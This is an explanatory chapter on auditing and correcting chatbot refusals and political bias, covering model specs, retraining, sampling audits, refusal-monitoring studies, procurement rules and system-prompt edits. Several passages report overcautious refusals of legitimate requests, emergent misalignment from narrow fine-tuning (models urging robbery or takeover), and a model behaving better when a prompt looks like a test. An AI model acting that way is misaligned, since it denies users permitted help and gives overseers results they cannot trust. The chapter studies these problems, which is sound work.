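The main attraction of building rules from collected cases is that people who will never agree about abortion might still agree about most of this table. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed this approach for AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a project in which researchers asked members of the public whether newly generated cases belonged in the collection, then had them judge an AI's answers to those cases. It argues that cases can give a model more specific guidance than principles can. Its author has since started working with the researchers, so this isn't a detached assessment.

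But agreeing on cases doesn't automatically produce a rule. Yang and Crosier Samuel's class voted on whether an image generator should make certain pictures, such as a Renaissance-style beheading and a plane hitting the Eiffel Tower. The students then tried to write policies that matched their votes, but every policy had loopholes. Nora's table similarly fails to cover the campaign manager.

*Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes relying on the cases themselves, so that whoever has to decide looks up earlier cases, picks those that apply and reasons from them. This would work well for the person reviewing the next complaint. The paper adds that training a classifier on human-labeled examples is also a way of deciding by cases. But unlike a judge, who can name the precedent behind a ruling, a trained model keeps no record of which examples led to a refusal.

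### Amending the specification

The company may find that its written specification already covers Nora's request. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the rules in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. Another rule called for an objective point of view, which TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". The first rule favors writing Nora's speech, but the second could lead a cautious model to refuse. OpenAI also said that edition embraced people's freedom to debate "without arbitrary restrictions", so the refusal would probably have been a fault in the model and not OpenAI's policy. If so, the company may only need to add Nora's case to the specification as an example.

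Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts like this on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and used AI models to write requests that force a choice between two of those values. They compared how twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests.

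For each of the two values, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. If six models wrote Nora's speech and received a 5 for intellectual freedom, while six refused and received a 1, the standard deviation would be 2, above the study's cutoff of 1.5. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

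The researchers designed the scenarios to cause conflicts, so these counts don't mean that ordinary users run into one most of the time. The comparison with OpenAI's specification is more useful. If a rule is clear, at least one of five very different answers should comply with it. But where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five broke the specification in 9.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The researchers traced some of these failures to the specification's wording, such as a clash between assuming good intentions and avoiding possible harm.

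The three AI models that judged compliance often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied it. One judge saw no false statements in it, while another considered the omissions themselves a breach of factual accuracy. A debate speech also leaves things out on purpose, so the company should settle this point explicitly:

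> When a user asks for an argument on one side of a moral or political dispute, write it to the same standard whichever side the user picks. The argument may leave out opposing points, but it may not invent facts or justify violence.

People can still disagree about how to apply this wording. All the OpenAI models tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this violated the rule about the spectrum of opinion, and point out that the specification told models to help a tobacco company with a business plan without moralizing. But the vaccine essay's main claim is factual and the evidence is strongly against it, while Nora's main claim is about what the law should be. A company can reasonably treat the two requests differently, but its specification should say so.

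### Writing and grading examples

The company now needs requests with good answers for training, and separate requests for testing. In 2025, OpenAI said it planned to add cases from real use to its own test prompts, so a complaint like Nora's could become a permanent test. OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. It said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives but had led to some changes.

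For the test, the company could borrow a method from Anthropic, whose evaluation gives the model a pair of opposing requests on each of 150 political topics. Abortion is among the broad categories. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the evaluation measures whether both sides get equally good help, whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments and how often the model refuses. Counting refusals separately is important because a model that refuses both sides may look even-handed. The counterargument measure suits Nora's request less well, since she asked for a speech that wins a debate.

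Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic concedes there is no agreed definition of political bias. The grading can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 as an additional grader on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Nora got almost exactly this kind of answer, so people should read some of the pairs that pass.

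### Retraining without changing something else

The quickest option is to add the new rule to the system prompt. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) warn that such a rule joins a hierarchy of other instructions and can't guarantee the model's behavior. In a small experiment from the Harvard class, Hugh Van Deventer tested an ordinary and a safety-trained version of the same model with system prompts ranging from nothing to 30 rules. Vague or missing prompts tended to increase needless refusals, but the choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of prompt.

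Training has a stronger effect, which can spread to subjects the developer didn't mean to change. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including some about killing people or taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. The best-known rate of such answers, about 20%, came from eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

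Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. For a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the malicious answers.

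Later studies mostly confirm that the effect exists, but disagree about how common and durable it is:

- Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both very large. It usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill the model was supposed to learn.
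- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the model almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers. That is a reason for some caution about quick cures in general.
- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tuned three models on narrow medical, finance and sports data. Between 27% and 35% of their answers to prompts outside those subjects were misaligned.

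Soligo et al. (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that training tends to produce general misbehavior because it fits the training data better and is more stable than misbehavior limited to the narrow task. They were able to train a model to misbehave only on the narrow task by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

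Nora's company doesn't need to worry much that training its chatbot to write debate speeches will make it recommend crimes such as bank robbery. The experiments trained models to give bad answers, whereas the company is teaching a legitimate one, and training on correct advice did no harm in Wang and colleagues' tests. A more likely problem is that the model will learn to refuse less in general.

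Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested something close to this. They trained two small models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, and measured refusals in seven areas. Refusals sometimes also fell in unrelated areas, such as requests involving bias, especially after the training on safety. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas largely restored the refusals. They didn't test political speeches, and larger models may behave differently, but the repair needs so few examples that the company should use it anyway. Its training data should include requests the model must still refuse, such as the speech about the murdered doctor.

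### Testing the correction

Suppose the company first trains only on speeches the model should write, then tries again with some required refusals mixed in. It tests each version on 100 new requests of each kind, with these invented results:

| Desired result | Old model | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a speech against legal abortion | 38 | 97 | 96 |
| Writes a speech for legal abortion | 96 | 97 | 96 |
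| Leaves out made-up statistics | 91 | 83 | 92 |
| Refuses to justify murdering a doctor | 99 | 86 | 99 |

If the company tested only Nora's complaint, it would choose the first attempt, which is slightly better on speeches but much more likely to justify murder. The company should release the second attempt instead. People also need to compare the quality of the speeches, because the model could write a rousing speech for one side and a dull one for the other.

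The company should also test the model on subjects unrelated to abortion, since side effects can appear anywhere. Even extensive tests can miss them, as OpenAI learned from a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

### What a refused user is owed

If Facebook removes a post in the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires it to give the user specific reasons, including the facts and the rule behind the decision. Facebook must also say whether software was involved and how to challenge the outcome. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. A platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, and can't use software alone to decide complaints.

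These duties fit Nora's case badly because her chat was private and the company did not remove anything she had posted. Article 17 fits better if a company that stores users' chats suspends an account over what the user typed.

Chatbot companies could offer reasons and appeals voluntarily, but in late 2024 few had clear procedures for doing so. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the policies of 14 text and image generators, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They also collected 1,123 Reddit posts about creative work with six of the tools and analyzed 130 of them, chosen at random, along with 3,839 comments.

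| | Owed for a removed post under the Act | What the study found at generative tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The facts, the rule and any use of software | Often a generic notice or a plain refusal; users of five of the six tools complained about explanations |
| Appeal | A free complaint system, with qualified staff supervising | Five of 14 policies clearly described a non-legal appeal, mostly for account restrictions |
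| Correction | Reversal without undue delay | Some users waited months or never got a reply |

One user needed five months to recover an OpenAI account. Another appealed to Midjourney and got a message that its "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably against the rules. DreamStudio's help page suggested that people unhappy with a blurred image try a different prompt.

People are more likely to write on Reddit about a refusal that annoyed them, so the study can't show how often refusals are wrong. Users of all six tools also shared examples of the filters stopping malicious requests. Gao and colleagues looked only at American companies' policies and viewed them from American internet addresses, so they didn't test compliance with European law. The companies may have changed their procedures since the study.

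The finding about explanations is likely to last longer, because it reflects how chatbots work. A user who asks a chatbot why it refused gets newly generated text, which may have nothing to do with the actual cause. When a filter blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes, ChatGPT honestly told the user it didn't know why. A company can record which filter blocked a request and tell the user. If the refusal came from the model's weights, there is no such record, so the company can only name the rule the model was supposed to follow and have a person judge whether it applied.

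For Nora, that person could also rerun her request with an instruction that allows the speech, so that she has it before the debate. Retraining will probably take longer. When retraining is finished, the company should tell her whether it changed the rule.

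## Auditing a model by sampling its answers

So far, Nora's company has tested its retrained model only on requests that its own staff wrote. To estimate how often the model still refuses one side of an argument in ordinary use, the company would have to run a sampling audit, in which it grades a random sample of the model's answers and estimates the overall rate from them. Platforms have long used the same method to estimate how much bad content they miss, which they can't learn by counting the posts they remove.

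### How platforms measure what they miss

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the percentage of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company takes a sample of views, sends the videos to reviewers and leaves out spam. Because it samples views, a video with a million views is far more likely to be included than one with only a few.

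If reviewers checked a plain random sample, they would spend nearly all their time on videos that break no rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube reduces this waste. Software scores videos for risk, and YouTube divides the views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one. It samples the riskier groups more heavily, then weights each group's result by its real share of views. In Barnett's worked example, the safest group has 80% of the views but gets about half of the day's 4,000 samples. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a plain random sample of the same size.

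YouTube estimated the rate at 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points, for the first quarter of 2021. In a review that Google commissioned and paid for, Barnett calls the method "statistically sound" but doesn't evaluate the risk scores or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The narrow margin covers only sampling error. If reviewers consistently misread a rule, a larger sample would narrow the margin further without correcting their mistake.

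The rate also depends on the rules, so it can change even if people watch the same videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly raised it.

Meta calls its own measure prevalence. Two people may label the same sampled view, and a third breaks any tie. Where violations are too rare to estimate, Meta gives only an upper limit. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events, so its moderation may not have gotten worse.

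Meta leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, but an auditor of a chatbot can't, because nearly all of the chatbot's answers are in private conversations.

### Deciding what to count

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot breaks our rule against praising mass murderers. Graders would disagree about what "praise" means, so she might count an answer as a violation if, in the chatbot's own voice, it presents a mass killing as justified or the killer as admirable for it. Quoting a killer's admirers would then be allowed. She also has to decide whether praise of John Brown counts, and whether a film monologue in a killer's voice does. She should settle the definition before she sees any answers, because afterward she could pick whichever one gives the result she expected.

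She then needs a set of prompts. Hao and colleagues define an image generator's "safe rate" as the share of its images that aren't harmful in response to a defined set of prompts. The rate therefore depends on the prompts chosen, and about half of their 10,226 were adversarial, meaning written to provoke harmful images.

Suppose our chatbot breaks the rule in 5% of answers to adversarial prompts and 0.01% of answers to ordinary ones. If half the test prompts are adversarial, the overall violation rate in the audit will be about 2.5%. If one user prompt in a thousand is adversarial, the rate in real use will be about 0.015%. Both figures are correct, but a critic will probably quote the first, while the company quotes the second. An auditor should report a separate rate for each kind of prompt and state what proportion of the prompts were adversarial.

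The company can draw prompts from its own logs, but outsiders have to write prompts or rely on donated conversations. Outsiders can't learn from either how often real users get a bad answer.

The auditor also needs to know whether she is measuring the model or its use. After a massacre, more people will ask about the killer, so the number of bad answers can rise even if the model hasn't changed. She should use the same prompts and settings when comparing two versions of a model, but she needs a fresh sample of users' questions to measure what users are getting. A company that only reuses old prompts could keep reporting good results while its chatbot praises the killer in a recent massacre those prompts don't cover.

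### What no violations in 3,000 answers means

If the auditor grades 3,000 independent answers and finds no violations, the true violation rate could still be above zero. By the formula for reproducing Dana's answer, a model with a violation rate of 0.1% would give 3,000 clean answers only about 5% of the time, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. For $n$ clean answers, the bound is roughly $3/n$. The table shows how many violations a day a clean sample can't rule out for a service that gives a billion answers a day.

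| Answers graded, none bad | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number may be zero. They apply only if the sample came from all the answers the service gives. Such a sample is a poor test of a specific rule. If one prompt in 100,000 is about a mass murderer, a random sample of 3,000 will most likely contain none, and a clean result is almost no evidence of how the chatbot answers such prompts. The auditor can use YouTube's solution and sample prompts about killers heavily, then weight the result by how common those prompts are.

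### Why paraphrases count for less

If an auditor writes 100 prompts and has a model paraphrase each one 30 ways, the resulting 3,000 answers will be less informative than answers to 3,000 distinct prompts. A chatbot that handles "Was the gunman a hero?" well will probably do the same with "Would you call the gunman heroic?", so the second answer adds much less information than an answer about a different killer in a different kind of conversation.

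Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If an audit has $n$ answers in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (always the same), the audit is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 3,000 answers in groups of 30 and $\rho=0.5$, that comes to 194. A clean result then gives an upper bound of about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. The auditor can't estimate $\rho$ from a sample with no violations, so she should take a cautious value from earlier audits.

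Asking the same prompt many times creates the same problem. Hao and colleagues generated 40,904 images, four for each prompt. If $\rho$ were 0.5, those would be worth about 16,400 independent images. Repeats are still useful for learning how the model responds to one prompt, but to estimate an overall rate, it is better to ask many different prompts once each.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

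Nobody wants to read 3,000 answers about massacres, so most auditors have another model grade them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity, $s$) and correctly clears 98% of acceptable answers (its specificity, $c$). If the true rate is $p$, the grader will flag a share

$$q=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)$$

of all answers. Solving for the true rate gives

$$p=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

If the grader flags 3% of the answers, the true rate is about $0.01/0.88$, or 1.1%. Of the 90 flagged answers, only about 31 really break the rule.

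The estimate is uncertain because both the flagged share and the grader's error rates are estimates. Sampling error alone could put the flagged share anywhere from about 2.4% to 3.6%, which corresponds to a true rate between 0.4% and 1.8%. If the grader's specificity is 97%, false alarms would explain all 90 flags, and the true rate could be zero. To measure the specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 3,000 acceptable answers, as many as the audit contains.

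It takes less work to have people read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. Reading the 90 flagged answers gets rid of most false alarms, and the sample gives some idea of what the grader missed. This also gives the company real examples to fix.

Human graders also make mistakes. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. The models were more consistent, as Anthropic concludes, but they weren't necessarily more accurate, because two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

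### A study of refusals over time

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that repeats an audit every two weeks, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, with 20 more that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia articles and sent each article to a model after the words "repeat after me:". They counted a refusal when the model explicitly declined and didn't repeat the text. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text.

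| System | Articles refused or flagged, September 2025 | On sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek's overall refusal rate is unremarkable, but it refused nearly a third of the articles on sensitive Chinese topics. An auditor who reported only the overall rate would have missed the most important result in the study. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. One flagged passage was about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

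The difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matches OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refuses less, but it depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Dai and colleagues report that 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two models' rates would be nearly the same, at a little under 1.2%. Dai and colleagues had a reason to include them, since GPT-4.1 refused the article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases. Length may sometimes be an excuse, although the excuse is also text that the model generated. The count also leaves out answers that seem to comply but change or omit the text, which they found increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5.

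The repeated audits detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had at most ten articles, so this was an increase of four articles or fewer. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles about abortion, which raised its refusal rate for that category from zero to 20%. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was then passing a law against abortion medication, but say they can only speculate about a connection.

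AI Watchman's results should also be read with some caution because it tracks 52 categories on several systems. If one in 20 trend lines gave a false alarm by chance, tracking five systems would produce an average of 13 false alarms per round.

The researchers therefore repeated the test 100 times for each of four articles. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and it never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular audits. A single test has a one-in-four chance of missing a refusal that frequent. The repeated tests make it much more credible that the model's handling of abortion had changed, but they can't show whether a lawyer, an engineer or a retraining run caused the change.

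The test also differs from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, and the researchers had to use the API instead of ChatGPT itself. They emulated ChatGPT by combining the endpoint's flags with the GPT models' refusals, based on earlier research into how ChatGPT works. The setup doesn't include chatbots' memory of their users, which changed answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

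A company could also notice that thousands of prompts start with the same three words and arrive every two weeks, and treat them differently. There is no sign that OpenAI or DeepSeek did this. A model could also learn in training to behave better when a prompt looks like a test. An auditor can check for this by mixing in real users' requests and comparing the results with those on similar test prompts. If the model does much better on the test prompts, she shouldn't trust the score.

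SpeechMap runs a broader audit, putting thousands of prompts to every major model as it comes out. It publishes its results, code and data, so critics of its grading can regrade the same answers. This makes its advocacy less of a problem than it would be in a secret audit. SpeechMap also reports that Claude's consumer app sometimes switches to a weaker model mid-conversation and discloses this only in a label. An audit has to record which model gave each answer, or it may combine two models' refusals into one rate.

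### Two tests of political bias

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but measuring political bias first requires a definition. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. One question on immigration contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and another begins "Our country is being invaded".

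GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing without a valid reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The two older models scored at worst 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The scores measure severity as well as frequency, so 0.107 doesn't mean that 10.7% of answers were biased. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. Charged liberal questions produced the least objective answers. A company might have preferred to leave that result out, so publishing it counts in OpenAI's favor.

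OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Critics can't sample this traffic themselves, but the total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 is about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased. At a billion answers a day, 0.01% would be 100,000 biased answers a day. With a rate this low, the grader can't be wrongly flagging a large share of answers, but it could be missing many biased ones. If it catches only half of them, the true limit is 0.02%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample size, the grader's error rate or the score at which an answer counts as biased.

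Anthropic's test uses opposing requests, as described for Nora's case, in 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models, including itself.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four models' scores are too close to rank with confidence. If each pair either passed or failed, and all 1,350 were independent, the margin of error for a score of 94% would be about 1.3 points. The pairs cover only 150 topics, so the real margin is probably wider. Anthropic calls the four models similarly even-handed, which is fair, especially since two competitors scored higher than its own.

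The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic ran Claude with the system prompt from the Claude app, which tells the model to be balanced, and ran GPT-5 without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the test doesn't show how the Claude app compares with ChatGPT. Gemini also had no system prompt and still came first, so the missing prompt doesn't necessarily explain GPT-5's lower score. Llama 4's result depends most on the grader, since Anthropic found the biggest disagreement with GPT-5's grading there.

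The two companies also disagree about what a good answer is. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay for closing the border and gets one with no counterarguments. OpenAI's test doesn't penalize this, because the user asked for one side. Anthropic's main measure doesn't either, provided the essay for the opposite side is equally good, but its separate measure of opposing perspectives gives credit for sentences with "however" and "although". Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, which is low for a reader who wants balance but may be too high for one who wants a usable essay.

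Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's graders look for evidence of similar strength on both sides, but on some questions the evidence is much stronger on one side. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be even-handed between praising the gunman and condemning him, either. Sampling more answers can't settle which disputes deserve equal treatment, so somebody has to decide that before an auditor can start counting.

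### What federal buyers ask for

The US government made such a decision for the models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. His memo expires after two years unless his office decides otherwise.

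Agencies must put the two principles into new contracts for language models and ask each vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. Unlike China's standard, the memo doesn't set a number of questions or a pass mark. In May, DOE (2026) turned the memo into mandatory policy for the Energy Department's contracts.

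Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. This is a weakness because a vendor can choose the topics, the prompts and the grader. Still, the OpenAI and Anthropic tests show that a vendor's own evaluation can be informative if the vendor publishes enough for others to check. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so an agency could rerun the test on the system it is buying.

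The order also says that developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A sample of answers can reveal a slant but can't show that anyone intended it. To show intent, an agency would need records of how the company trained the model. The memo's optional list includes training activities, system prompts and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It has no entry for changes that American officials requested, which is what SpeechMap wanted to know about Fable 5.

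The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has proposed a stronger system. Under the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could test a model at any time "as deployed and configured for government users". This would avoid testing a version nobody uses. The government could also keep its questions and methods secret, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. But a contractor that can't see how the government tested its model can't tell whether a bad score comes from the model or from a grader's false alarms. A better rule would require the government to publish the definition of a violation and the sample size, keep unused prompts secret and show the contractor every answer that failed.

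The definition is the most important part to publish because it is the part people disagree about. The draft gives "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. If an employee asks for hiring advice and the model suggests advertising the job more widely to attract different applicants, one grader could consider that ordinary advice and another could consider it a violation. A supporter and an opponent of the order could therefore grade the same sample of answers and report very different violation rates.

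According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" toward unbiased AI, and the June draft dropped that qualifier. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that comments were due by 3 August. CGP (2026), which represents contractors, commented that most contractors build on or use other companies' models and generally can't guarantee neutrality.

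They have a point, and it applies to developers too. No sample can prove that a model is never biased, so a contract that only requires neutrality leaves both sides to argue over every bad answer. They would do better to agree on a maximum rate of biased answers, a set of test prompts and a margin of error.

The March draft would sensibly require contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to both versions for 30 days before a major new version replaces the old one. An agency could put the same 3,000 prompts to both. If violations rose from 1% to 2%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points even if the two sets of answers were independent, so the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. The agency could then object while the old model was still running.

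## Reading and changing the system prompt

An operator can change a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the AI nonprofit CivAI says this can alter the chatbot's behavior quickly, without a full update.

A model with weights $\theta$ gives an answer $y$ with probability $P_\theta(y\mid s,x)$, where $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ is the user's message. Editing the prompt changes only $s$, while further training changes $\theta$.

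One line in the system prompt can greatly change how likely an answer is. In the example of Dana's question, "Yes" had a probability of 0.6% at a temperature of 1. If a new line about not being afraid to offend raised the model's score for "Yes" from 0 to 3, that probability would rise to 11%.

The system prompt is also the easiest layer to publish, because it is ordinary prose. But it may have several authors. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the model's developer writes some instructions and companies that build on the model add others. Each usually sees only the part it wrote, and the user often sees none of it. Asking the chatbot to recite its instructions isn't reliable, since it may refuse or make them up.

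### Separating the prompt from the weights

Suppose three chatbots each praise the gunman in 12% of their answers to a set of questions, and their operators all publish their system prompts. A critic can put the same questions to each model through its API, with and without the published prompt, and compare the results with the app's answers.

| Setup | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
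| API, no system prompt | 1% | 12% | 1% |
| API, published prompt | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| App | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Likely cause | The published prompt | The weights | Something else in the app |

For chatbot C, the cause could be an unpublished instruction, the user's stored history, a web search or a different version of the model. The critic can narrow this down by using a new account and switching off search.

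The test isn't always conclusive. A developer may add its own instructions to API requests, and outsiders can't remove them. The prompt and the weights also interact, so an instruction to be blunt might do no harm to one model and lead another to praise killers. If the prompt seems to be the cause, the critic can remove one line at a time and rerun the questions, a method engineers call ablation.

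The *New York Times* ran a test like this on Grok in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts xAI had used at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says the opposite, so the edit seems to have made the answer less accurate as well as more conservative.

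By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially those on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk presumably did not want the leftward shift, since he had complained that Grok was too "woke".

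The *Times* also tested a business version without these instructions, called "Unprompted Grok", and got much more neutral answers. The Decoder concludes that the public chatbot's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. This is reasonable, because the answers changed when the reporters changed the prompt. It's less certain that they recreated what Grok told users in May, because an old prompt gives the old answers only if the weights are also the same.

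### A sentence about the audience

A system prompt can shift political answers without mentioning politics at all. Neumann and colleagues asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for 200-word descriptions of 50 groups, such as centrists. They identified the user as a member of one group or another, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. A program then scored how negative each description was. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to a user from group $i$, the spread for group $j$ is

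$$B_j=\max_i s_{i,j}-\min_i s_{i,j}$$

A large spread means the model describes the same people quite differently to different users. Identifying the user in the system prompt instead of the message increased the average spread by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It made no real difference for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists help preserve economic inequality. When it identified the user as a nationalist, Claude wrote that centrists often lack courage. Both users got a neutral description of centrists when they identified themselves in their messages.

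The researchers attribute the difference to position, but they also changed the wording. Their system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. The extra instruction could explain much of the effect. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

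The rankings changed too. In one scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four patients by who should get an organ transplant first. The order was A, B, C, D when the statement that the user was Black appeared in the user's message, and A, C, B, D when it appeared in the system prompt. Five of the six possible pairs of patients kept their order and one switched, so Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of how well two rankings agree, is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

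Neumann and colleagues want audits to cover system prompts. This seems right whether position or wording caused the differences, since an auditor who tests the model without its system prompt would miss either effect.

### The edits of February and May 2025

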